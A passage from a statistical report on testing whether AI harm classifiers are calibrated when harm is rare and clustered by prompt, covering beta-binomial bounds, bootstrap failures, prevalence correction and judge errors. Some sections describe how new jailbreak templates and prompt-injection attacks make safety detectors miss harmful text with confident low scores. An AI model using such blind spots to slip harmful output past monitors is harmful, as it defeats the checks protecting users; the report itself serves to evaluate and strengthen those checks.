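where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated average, SE is its standard error and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between clusters. Testing more clusters shrinks SE but leaves $\tau$ unchanged.

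Suppose that, among responses scored 0.05, the log-odds of harm vary between templates with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the average template has a harm rate of 4%. An evaluator tests 50 templates, with enough responses to measure each one's rate closely. The confidence interval for the average template runs from about 3.3% to 4.8%, while the prediction interval for a new template runs from about 1% to 14%. A developer who expects attackers to invent new templates should pay more attention to the prediction interval.

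The confidence interval excludes 5%, but the classifier may still be calibrated. Templates with high harm rates raise the overall rate more than those with low rates reduce it, so about 5% of all responses are harmful even though the average template's rate is 4%. Calibration concerns the overall rate, which an ordinary reliability diagram estimates. The curve for an average cluster estimates that cluster's rate instead, so an evaluator shouldn't use its band to test calibration.

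The study's simulations compared every method with the true curve for an average cluster. An ordinary smooth curve that ignored clusters did considerably worse in all 16 settings, partly because it estimates the overall rate instead. Two-stage curves fitted with splines, which are smoothly joined polynomials, did best in 14 settings, and the mixed model did best in the other two.

The 95% prediction intervals covered the new clusters' true risks 95% of the time for the two-stage spline method and for grouping into tenths, 94% for the mixed model, and 83% for two-stage curves fitted with a different smoother. These figures are averages over the whole range of predictions. Coverage was worse at the extremes, and most of a safety classifier's predictions are at the low extreme. The simulated tests also had plenty of data. Each used 100,000 patients from 30 clusters, with about 1,000 events per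 cluster, and 30% of patients had the outcome.

A second set of simulations used synthetic patients based on records from 10 hospitals. When each hospital had few events, the mixed model gave the most accurate curves for individual hospitals. An evaluator could therefore use the mixed model to see which templates a classifier gives inaccurate probabilities for, and two-stage spline curves for the prediction interval.

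### Bayesian intervals for small samples

Most of these methods require many clusters. A hierarchical Bayesian model can also give an interval for a small test set, because it combines the data with prior assumptions about how clusters vary. Bowyer and colleagues tested such a model on simulated language model evaluations.

In their simulation, a model has an overall success rate $\theta$, and each cluster of questions has its own rate $\theta_t$, drawn from the distribution

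$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big)$$

The parameter $d$ controls how similar the clusters are, and the correlation between outcomes in a cluster is $1/(1+d)$. To calculate an interval, the method draws many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of successes in every cluster. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights and takes percentiles of $\theta$. In a calibration test, an evaluator could apply this method to a bin by treating each prompt as a cluster and each harmful response as a success.

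Bowyer and colleagues compared the clustered Bayesian interval with several others on data sets of 3 to 100 questions. The others included normal-approximation intervals with ordinary and clustered standard errors, and exact and Wilson intervals that ignored the clusters. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every sample size.

That simulation favored the Bayesian method, because the data came from the same model and priors that the method used. Under those conditions, a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage at any sample size, apart from computational errors. The clustered standard errors didn't have this advantage, so their failure is more informative, and it agrees with the calculation above for five or ten clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated success rates from distributions that didn't match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally covered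 the true value at least as often as the normal approximations did.

Bowyer and colleagues give $d$ an exponential prior with a mean of 1, which puts half its weight on correlations above 0.59 and only about a 1 in 8,000 chance on a correlation below 0.1. Data from many clusters would outweigh this prior, but with a handful of prompts, the interval could be much too wide for a classifier whose residuals are only weakly correlated. An evaluator could instead base the prior on residual correlations from earlier tests of the same classifier, and show how the band changes when the prior favours correlations near 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3.

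## What can be tested when harm is both rare and correlated?

Suppose a bin holds 2,000 responses scored 0.001, with 20 responses to each of 100 prompts. If the classifier is calibrated, the bin should contain about two harmful responses. But if responses to the same prompt tend to turn out alike, both may come from one prompt, leaving the evaluator with only one independent piece of evidence about harm. The evidence is therefore limited by how many prompts produce any harm.

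### Counting harmful prompts

The beta-binomial model gives each prompt its own risk of harm, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $p$ and variance $\rho\,p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation. Each response to a prompt is then harmful with that probability, independently of the other responses. Bowyer and colleagues used this model for their clustered Bayesian intervals. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026) applies it to meta-analyses of medical trials, where rare outcomes leave many trials with no events.

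With $p = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.1$, only about 2% of prompts have a risk above 1%, but they produce more than 90% of the harm. Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, give a formula for the chance of any given count in a cluster. For a count of zero in $m$ responses, it becomes

$$P(\text{no harm}) = \prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)+j\rho}{(1-\rho)+j\rho}$$

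Each factor is the chance that the next response is harmless, given that the first $j$ were harmless. The first response has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. After 19 harmless responses, the twentieth has a 0.03% chance, because the prompt is probably one of the safe ones.

For the 100 prompts, the model gives these results:

| | Independent responses | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses expected | 2 | 2 |
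| Prompts expected to produce any harm | 1.98 | 1.08 |
| Chance of no harm in the whole bin | 0.135 | 0.34 |

Kaur notes that any positive correlation raises the chance of observing no harm. In the running example, 8,000 responses are each scored 0.001. Suppose they consist of 20 responses to each of 400 prompts. If the classifier is calibrated, the chance that none of the responses is harmful is 1.3% when responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, compared with 0.03% when all responses are independent.

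### The upper bound after a clean result

When harm is rare, the chance of finding no harmful prompts is close to $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the expected number of harmful prompts. The rule of three therefore still works if it is applied to prompts. The 95% upper bound is the rate that would produce about three harmful prompts on average.

For the bin of 2,000, the bound is 0.0015 if the responses are independent and 0.0028 under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1. A common shortcut is to divide 2,000 by the design effect of 2.9 and apply the rule of three to the resulting effective sample size of 690. This gives a bound of 0.0043, which is too high.

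The shortcut fails because the design effect measures the variance of the count. Much of that variance comes from the occasional prompt that produces many harmful responses, and how many it produces doesn't affect the chance of seeing none. At a rate of 0.001, the chance of seeing none would be 0.50 with an effective sample size of 690, but under the model it is 0.34. Kaur calls the shortcut a first-order heuristic and recommends an interval that models the dependence directly.

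The shortcut can miss a classifier that overstates harm. Suppose the scores had been 0.0035 and none of the 2,000 responses were harmful. The shortcut's bound includes 0.0035, so the evaluator would not reject calibration. But under the beta-binomial model, a calibrated classifier with those scores would see no harmful responses only about 2% of the time.

The bound rises quickly with the correlation:

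| Correlation | Harmful prompts expected at a rate of 0.001 | Beta-binomial upper bound | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.16% | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.28% | 0.43% |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.52% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.83% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The bound also depends on how risk varies between prompts, which the correlation doesn't fully determine. If a few prompts each have a risk of about 10% and the rest have none, the correlation is still 0.1 but the bound is 0.34%. If one prompt in ten gives the same outcome on all 20 tries and tries on the others are independent, the bound is 0.17%. These are roughly the highest and lowest bounds at that correlation, and the shortcut's 0.43% lies above both.

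Adding prompts lowers the bound much faster than adding responses per prompt. If the correlation is 0.1 and all 10,000 responses are harmless, the bound is 0.13% with 100 prompts and 100 responses to each, but 0.055% with 500 prompts and 20 responses to each.

### Where the cluster bootstrap breaks

The cluster bootstrap redraws whole prompts, so it needs several harmful ones to redraw. If only one of the 100 prompts produced harm, a resample leaves it out with probability

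$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The 95% band then always starts at zero, and its upper end ranges from 0.15% if one of that prompt's 20 responses was harmful to 3% if all of them were.

If no prompt produced harm, every resample has a rate of zero and the band has no width. In the worked case this happens in 34% of test sets, so a nominal 95% band can contain the true rate in at most 66% of them. The generalized estimating equations that Kaur suggests as an alternative to the beta-binomial model have the same problem, because they estimate the variance from differences between clusters, and there are no differences when no prompt produced harm.

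The same failure occurs in survey statistics. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, by Korn and Graubard, proposes a widely used interval that puts an effective sample size, estimated from the data, into the exact binomial formula. When the sample contains no positives, the effective sample size is undefined, so the method uses the full sample size, as if the items were independent.

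Ashley, Lee and Barden, in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, quote an example from Korn and Graubard. In a population with clusters of 100, one cluster in ten is entirely positive and the rest are entirely negative. A sample of ten whole clusters contains no positives 35% of the time, and the example's confidence interval then has an upper limit of 0.003, although the true rate is 0.10. Ashley and colleagues also simulated audit samples and found that nominal 95% intervals covered the true rate less than 91% of the time in some settings, including cluster samples with few clusters.

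### Why the correlation is so hard to estimate

A clean result contains no information that separates a low harm rate from a strong correlation. One harmful prompt doesn't help much either, because all it reveals about the correlation is how many of its 20 responses were harmful. At a harm rate of 0.001, the beta-binomial model gives these chances for a prompt that produced some harm:

| Correlation | One harmful response | Two | Three or more |
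|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 18% | 44% |

Two harmful responses to the same prompt would be strong evidence against independence. But they would barely help distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.3, because they are almost as likely with 0.3 as with 0.1. The distinction matters because the upper bounds for a clean result at those correlations differ by nearly a factor of two. A single harmful response would be weak evidence for independence, since it is only 1.7 times as likely under independence as with a correlation of 0.1.

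Even dozens of events may be too few to estimate the correlation precisely. *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates* (Kim, Troxel and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of ways to help people stop smoking, with 6,006 smokers at 54 companies. Only 80 of them (1.3%) stopped for six months. The estimated correlation within companies was 0.0045, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0117, so the upper end is more than 20 times the lower.

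*A simulation study of sample size for multilevel logistic regression models* found that nominal 95% intervals for the variation between clusters missed the true value 8.5% of the time when 45% of people had the outcome, and 10.7% of the time when 10% had it. An outcome rate of 10% was the lowest in the comparison, and it is still 100 times the rate in the bin.

An evaluator could estimate the correlation from responses with higher scores, where harm is common, and apply it to those with lower scores. This is risky because the correlation can be much weaker where harm is rarer, as it is in the shared normal effect model. It is safer to show the band or bound at several correlations, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, and report which of them change the conclusion.

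### Testing the total

The simplest remaining test compares the total number of harmful responses with the sum of the predictions. For the 8,000 responses scored 0.001, a calibrated classifier expects eight. To make a consistency band, the evaluator draws a risk for each of the 400 prompts from the beta distribution, draws 20 outcomes at that risk, adds up the harmful ones and repeats. In an earlier example, 30 of these responses were harmful, and the same simulation gives the chance of a count that high:

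| Correlation | 95% consistency band | Chance of 30 or more if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 14 | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 1 to 19 | about 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0 to 26 | about 1.4% |

An excess this large is hard to explain by chance at any of these correlations. Smaller errors are much easier to miss. If the true rate were double the prediction, the count would exceed the band 63% of the time if responses were independent, but only 28% if their correlation were 0.1.

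A wider bin contains more harmful prompts. One useful bin is everything below the developer's cutoff, because its number of harmful responses measures the harm that gets through. In the running example, 9,200 responses score below 0.05, and their predicted probabilities add up to 20. With a correlation of 0.1, the 95% band for the number of harmful responses is roughly 7 to 37. In the earlier example, 42 of these responses were harmful, which is above this band, so the test would still detect that the classifier understates harm below the cutoff.

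Extending the bin to all 10,000 responses would make the test worse for this purpose. The predictions would add up to 100, with 80 coming from the 800 highest-scoring responses. In the same example, the actual number of harmful responses is also exactly 100, because there are fewer than predicted at 0.05 and more than predicted at 0.001, and the two errors cancel. Even with a narrower bin, the evaluator can claim only that the bin's total is right.

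### Tests that do not need the correlation

An evaluator can avoid assuming a correlation by counting the prompts that produce at least one harmful response, instead of counting harmful responses. The chance that a prompt produces one is at most the sum of its responses' probabilities of harm, whatever the correlation between them. If 20 responses each have a true probability of 0.001, that chance is at most 2%. If the classifier is calibrated, then at most eight of 400 such prompts should produce a harmful response on average.

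If the prompts are independent, the evaluator can test calibration with the exact binomial distribution. If each prompt has a 2% chance of producing any harmful responses, 14 or more prompts would do so only about 3% of the time. If the 30 harmful responses came from at least 14 different prompts, the evaluator could therefore reject calibration without knowing the correlation. If they came from two prompts, the test would not reject calibration.

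The test has low power. With a correlation of 0.1, it detects a true rate four times the prediction about 80% of the time, but a doubled rate only about 5% of the time. It can show that the classifier understates harm, but not that it overstates harm, because strong correlation can also make harmful prompts very scarce. Without any limit on the correlation, the upper bound for 400 prompts with no harm is about 3/400, or 0.75%. If prompts from the same template are correlated, the evaluator has to count harmful templates instead of harmful prompts, and the running example has only 50 templates.

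Permutation tests compare two sets of prompts, for example to check whether responses with the same score are harmful more often when the prompts use a new jailbreak. The test shuffles the "new" and "old" labels among whole prompts many times and counts how often the shuffled difference in harm rates is at least as large as the real one. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, which studies cluster-randomised trials, notes that such methods are exact at any sample size.

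Even an exact permutation test can't detect a difference between the sets if there are too few harmful prompts. Suppose each set has 50 prompts. If there are four harmful prompts and all are in the new set, the one-sided P-value is 0.059. With five, it is 0.028, so at least five harmful prompts are needed to get below 0.05. Permutation also can't directly test whether one set matches its predictions, because calibration alone doesn't make any labels interchangeable.

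### What medical simulations found

Medical statisticians have tested several methods on clustered yes-or-no outcomes, but the events they call rare are usually much more common than harm in the bin. In *On Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, Saha and Miller simulated beta-binomial data with event rates from 5% to 50% and correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. One method they tested fits a beta-binomial model by maximum likelihood. At a 5% event rate, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time with 19 clusters and 95–97% of the time with 73. At other rates, coverage fell as low as 90%. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that was fitted, so the intervals could do worse on real data.

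Methods that summarise each cluster separately can fail badly. *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* cites a simulation with 50 clusters of about 40 patients, a median event rate of 7% and large differences between clusters. Calculating the log-odds in each cluster and then averaging them gave 95% intervals that covered the true rate only 10% of the time. Intervals from logistic regression with a random effect for each cluster covered it 94% of the time. Two-stage calibration curves may therefore also fail when harm is rare, although they gave the best prediction intervals in simulations where 30% of patients had the outcome.

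The log-odds are undefined for a cluster with no events, which is one cause of trouble. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues, 2022) adds half an event and half a non-event to every cluster. With this correction, unweighted cluster-level tests kept false alarms under control in nearly all settings with 8 to 30 clusters. The lowest control-group event rate in those settings was 10%. For a prompt with 20 harmless responses, the same correction gives an estimated harm rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. That is 24 times the predicted rate of 0.1%, so the correction would outweigh the data.

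Kim and colleagues simulated trials closer to the rare-harm case, with event rates of 2%, 5% and 10%. Random-effects regression did best overall. In trials with five centres and a 10% event rate, its 95% intervals for the treatment's odds ratio had about 95% coverage, compared with about 84% for generalized estimating equations. But at a 2% event rate with 500 or fewer participants, which means about ten events at most, every method gave biased estimates and had little power. They also excluded simulated trials with no events, which are the hardest case for a safety evaluator. They generated the data from a random-effects model, which they say probably favours random-effects regression.

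### Bayesian bounds depend on the prior

A Bayesian model gives an interval even when the data contain no harm. *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers* found that Bayesian intervals had coverage close to or above the nominal level in simulations of small multicentre studies with a 15% event rate in the control group. But the priors have far more influence on the interval when no harm is observed.

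For 100 prompts with 20 harmless responses each, different priors in the beta-binomial model give these 95% upper bounds:

| Prior for the harm rate | Prior for the correlation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Fixed at 0.1 | 0.28% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Fixed at 0.1 | 0.18% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | The prior used by Bowyer and colleagues | about 1.7% |

Both priors for the harm rate are standard choices meant to be neutral, but a classifier's prediction of 0.2% falls within the bound from one and outside the bound from the other. Winkler and colleagues warn that noninformative priors can conflict in this way when the data contain no events.

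The prior for the correlation matters even more here. Bowyer and colleagues' prior favours high correlations, and a clean result raises the estimated correlation further, because strong correlation makes clean results more likely. Readers can't interpret the bound unless the evaluator states both priors and shows how the bound changes under other priors.

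## How can calibration be checked at the harm rates of real use?

A classifier that is calibrated on a benchmark will usually overstate harm in real traffic, where harm is much rarer. An evaluator who knows how common harm is in both can correct the probabilities with simple arithmetic. Checking the corrected probabilities is harder, because it requires labeling real traffic, which contains very little harm.

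### Correcting for prevalence

The correction multiplies the odds of harm. If $\pi$ is the prevalence on the benchmark and $\pi'$ is the prevalence in traffic, a calibrated probability $p$ becomes $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose half of the benchmark is harmful and the classifier gives a text a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If one text in 1,000 is harmful in traffic, the odds become 9/999, and the probability falls to about 0.009. Scores that look almost the same on the benchmark can mean very different things in use:

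| Calibrated score on a half-harmful benchmark | Traffic prevalence 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.0089 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.091 |

If 0.1% of responses are harmful, a developer who wants to block responses with a true risk above 5% would need to set the threshold at a benchmark score of about 0.98.

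The correction also widens the bands in relative terms. Suppose 100 benchmark texts have a score of 0.9 and 90 of them are harmful. The exact 95% interval for their harm rate is 82% to 95%. After correction to a prevalence of 0.1%, the interval is 0.5% to 1.9%, so its upper end is about four times its lower end. It is this wide because the corrected probability depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless texts, and only ten of these texts are harmless.

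On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every prediction. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), which studies clinical risk scores, chooses the constant that makes the average corrected probability equal the observed rate in a labelled pilot sample, then tests the result on different people. For a safety classifier, a pilot of 10,000 responses might contain ten harmful ones. The 95% interval for that count runs from about 5 to 18, so the small corrected probabilities could all be too high or all be too low by a factor of about two.

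An evaluator can also reweight a benchmark to imitate a lower prevalence. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) did this with two safety benchmarks that were 38% and 43% unsafe. It compared averaging a model's scores over several instructions with using the single best instruction. At 25% prevalence, averaging had clearly lower ECE for 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. At 5%, averaging had clearly lower ECE for only ten, and the single instruction had clearly lower ECE for the other four. A prevalence of 5% is still 50 times that in the example above.

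### How attacks break the correction

The correction assumes that harmful texts have the same score distribution in traffic as on the benchmark, and that harmless texts do too. Benchmarks often include harmless texts chosen because they look dangerous. If these are ten times as likely to score 0.9 as ordinary harmless texts, the corrected probability of 0.009 is too low by a factor of about nine.

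Attackers can change the scores of harmful texts. Suppose a classifier gives only low and high scores. On a half-harmful benchmark, 95% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones score high. Then a new attack spreads, and only 40% of harmful texts in traffic score high. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the correction gives these probabilities:

| Score | Corrected probability | Actual harm rate |
|---|---|---|
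| Low | 0.005% | 0.063% |
| High | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The classifier now understates harm by a factor of 12 among low-scoring texts, which are the ones a developer would allow. But the corrected probabilities still add up to about 990 harmful texts per million, close to the true 1,000, so a check of the total would miss the problem.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found large changes of this kind in three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. If the assumption held, a detector with a fixed cutoff would miss the same share of every kind of attack, but the share missed ranged from 1% to 97% across the detectors and kinds of attack. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 0.01 or less.

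ECE can hide such failures. In one test on 838 texts, 60 of them attacks, a detector had an apparently good ECE of 0.062 but gave the attacks an average probability of only about 0.09. A detector that always output zero would have had an ECE of 0.072, which is barely worse. Biswas proves that $m$ confidently missed attacks among $N$ texts can add at most $m/N$ to ECE, so these misses have little effect on ECE when attacks are rare.

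*Available Guardrails* (2026) tests the two kinds of change separately, on models that sort users' requests and decline to answer when unsure. When the share of requests outside the models' scope rose to 30%, 93.5% of accepted answers were correct after reweighting with the true prevalence, and 86.7% after reweighting with an estimated prevalence. The paper then turns some of the models' confident correct answers into errors, which changes what a score means. With 5% turned into errors, 91.3% of accepted answers were correct after recalibrating on new labels, but with 10%, no run could certify a usable cutoff.

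Knowing the true prevalence doesn't help if the scores no longer separate the classes. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, a classifier found none of the highest-risk cases in one data source, even after a correction using that source's true prevalence. Unlabelled traffic isn't always enough either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a proof about classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict its errors. The proof shows that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can keep such a classifier calibrated after every update to the model. An evaluator therefore needs some labels from current traffic.

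### Labelling more of the high scores

A random sample of traffic spends most of its labels on responses with very low scores. Suppose a classifier has scored a million responses, about 0.1% of them harmful, and the evaluator can afford 10,000 labels:

| Predicted probability | Responses in traffic | Random sample: labelled (harmful expected) | Sample by score: labelled (harmful expected) | Weight in the sample by score |
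|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 980,000 | 9,800 (2.0) | 6,000 (1.2) | 163 |
| 0.01 | 18,000 | 180 (1.8) | 3,000 (30) | 6 |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 20 (6) | 1,000 (300) | 2 |

Sampling by score makes the test much more precise at a predicted probability of 0.01, where the 95% consistency band runs from 0.7% to 1.4%, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the random sample. It doesn't help with the lowest-scoring group, where the evaluator still expects only about one harmful response.

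Each response's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection. A labelled response with a score of 0.0002 had a chance of 6,000 in 980,000, so it stands for about 163 responses in traffic. The weighted harm rate in a bin is

$$\bar y_b = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} w_i y_i}{\sum_{i \in b} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $y_i$ is the harm label. If selection depends only on the score and every response in a bin has the same score, the weights are equal and cancel out. They matter when a bin covers several scores. Combining the two lower groups gives an expected harm rate of 0.35% without weights but 0.038% with them, which is the correct figure.

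*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest runs every day. It selects posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. The system adds a small constant to the score so that every post has some chance of selection, because no weighting could make up for posts that it can never select. For the same reason, a review queue containing only high-scoring posts can't test calibration at low scores.

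In production, sampling by risk raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In the paper's simulations, it narrowed the confidence interval for prevalence by about 46%. Squaring the risk score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score, because low-scoring posts were rarely selected and had very large weights when they were. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals became up to 63% wider.

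### One harmful item with a large weight

The evaluator could use a second classifier to find more of the harmful responses in the lowest group. Suppose it flags 9,800 of the group's 980,000 responses, including 157 of the 196 harmful ones. The evaluator labels 3,000 flagged responses, with a weight of about 3.3 each, and 3,000 unflagged ones, with a weight of about 323 each.

The flagged sample should contain about 48 harmful responses. The unflagged sample will contain none about 89% of the time. When it contains none, the estimated harm rate for the whole group is 0.016%, and an ordinary bootstrap gives a 95% band of about 0.012% to 0.021%. This band is far too narrow because the bootstrap treats the harm rate among unflagged responses as exactly zero. By the rule of three, 3,000 harmless responses are consistent with a rate of up to 0.1%. Allowing for this raises the upper limit for the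 whole group to about 0.115%, almost six times the predicted 0.02%.

If the unflagged sample contains one harmful response, the estimate triples to 0.049%, and that response accounts for over 99% of the estimated variance. The usual effective sample size for weighted data, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, doesn't reveal the problem, because it is about 3,060 whether or not the unflagged sample contains a harmful response. Dobi and colleagues therefore also track the number of violating posts, and their system reports when a few heavily weighted ones dominate an estimate. Experts check the most influential posts before the team accepts a sudden rise as real.

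Weights and clusters can go into the same band. For each cluster $c$, the evaluator adds up the weighted residuals:

$$D_c = \sum_{i \in c} w_i\,(y_i - p_i), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here SE is the standard error of the weighted gap between observed and predicted harm. A cluster bootstrap can also estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole clusters with their weights. Both methods fail when no heavily weighted item is harmful, so the evaluator should also report an exact upper bound on the harm rate for that part of the sample, counting clusters instead of responses if outcomes are correlated.

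### New prompts or more responses?

An evaluator who builds a test set instead of sampling traffic has to decide how many responses to collect for each prompt. If a new prompt costs $C$ times as much as generating and labelling one response, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest with about

$$m = \sqrt{C\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

responses per prompt. With a correlation of 0.1, that is three responses if a prompt costs the same as a response, and nine or ten if it costs ten times as much. In the second case, collecting 100 responses per prompt would roughly triple the variance for the same money. With logged traffic, new prompts cost nothing extra, so it's best to label one response to each.

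More responses do help estimate the risk of a particular prompt. Angell and colleagues used such estimates to predict the highest risk among prompts they hadn't tested. They had 25 rewritten versions of each request, made the prediction from 30% of all the rewrites, and checked it on the rest. The predictions were accurate, but they split the rewrites at random, so almost every request had rewrites in both sets. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of known requests but much weaker evidence about new requests.

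### When half the harm labels are false

Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful, and a judge model detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. In a random sample of 10,000 responses, ten of them harmful, it should flag nine harmful responses and about ten harmless ones. About half of its harm labels would then be false, and the measured harm rate would be 0.19% instead of 0.10%. Dobi and colleagues point out that for rare harm, false alarms matter much more than misses. Misses can at most lower the measured rate to zero, while false alarms can make it many times too high.

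The effect is worst at low scores. Among responses with a true rate of 0.02%, the same judge would measure about 0.12%, six times too high. Large weights make the effect worse. In the earlier example, the judge would wrongly label about three of the 3,000 unflagged responses as harmful. At a weight of 323 each, they would add almost 1,000 to the estimated number of harmful responses in a group that has only 196.

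The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the judge detects a share $r$ of harmful items and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the true rate $\theta$ follows from the measured rate $\theta_L$:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

Here that gives $(0.0019-0.001)/(0.9-0.001) = 0.001$, which is correct. But the evaluator has to know $f$ very precisely. Suppose people check the judge on 2,000 harmless responses and find two false alarms. The 95% interval for $f$ runs from 0.01% to 0.36%, so the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from below zero to 0.2%. Estimating $f$ to within 20% would take roughly 96,000 human-labeled harmless responses.

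Negative estimates do occur. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected its judge's results on film recommendations using only three human labels of one class, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates deteriorate sharply as the judge's quality, measured by $r - f$, falls. When harm is rare, they can be poor even with a good judge. In the example above, $r - f$ is 0.899, close to its maximum of 1, but the correction is still nearly useless.

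Having people check everything the judge flags takes much less work. In the example, they would read 19 responses, which removes the false alarms that the reviewers correctly identify. It doesn't find the harmful response that the judge missed, so people also need to check a sample of the responses that the judge passed, preferably with more from those the safety classifier scored highly. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, where a judge flagged nothing in one test set. No correction could recover the true rate without human labels.

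For a reliability diagram, the evaluator needs the judge's error rates for each range of classifier scores, because a judge probably makes more false alarms on harmless texts that look dangerous. The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the judge, which would make it look better calibrated than it is. Dobi and colleagues estimate their judge's error rates on a subsample drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main sample, so both reflect the same mix of content.

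### Estimating a very small probability

An evaluator would need about 12 million labels to detect that a predicted risk of one in a million is really two in a million. Some researchers instead try to estimate small probabilities without waiting for the event to happen at its natural rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in small language models with one to four layers. The rare event was that, given random input, the model would rank one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They picked events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true values. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so an ordinary random sample would usually contain no instance of the event.

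Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event, then weights each one to correct for the oversampling, as in sampling by score. Extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the event.

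Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to harmful responses. They draw responses to a prompt from a modified version of the model that produces harm more often. Each response $x_i$ then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one:

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{modified}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

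Here $k$ is the number of responses, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge marks the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, the method can estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. At that risk, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

An evaluator could use these estimates to directly test a classifier that predicts risk from the prompt alone. They could plot each prompt's estimated risk against its predicted risk instead of waiting for rare yes-or-no outcomes. The plot would show how accurate the predictions are on the chosen prompts, but a claim about traffic would still need a representative sample of prompts.

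The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. A few heavily weighted responses can dominate an estimate. The judge's false alarms also count as harm, so an estimate of one in 10,000 means little if the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000. The smallest estimates, such as the paper's 5 × 10⁻¹² risk for one request to Phi-4, are unchecked because the comparison left out prompts for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harm.

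### Scoring estimates near zero

The Brier score barely distinguishes one in a million from one in a billion, so researchers need another way to score such estimates. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is $q$ and the estimate is $p$, the loss is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at any scale. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often produces when it finds no example of the event. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting that curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

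Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a single estimate, it is

$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

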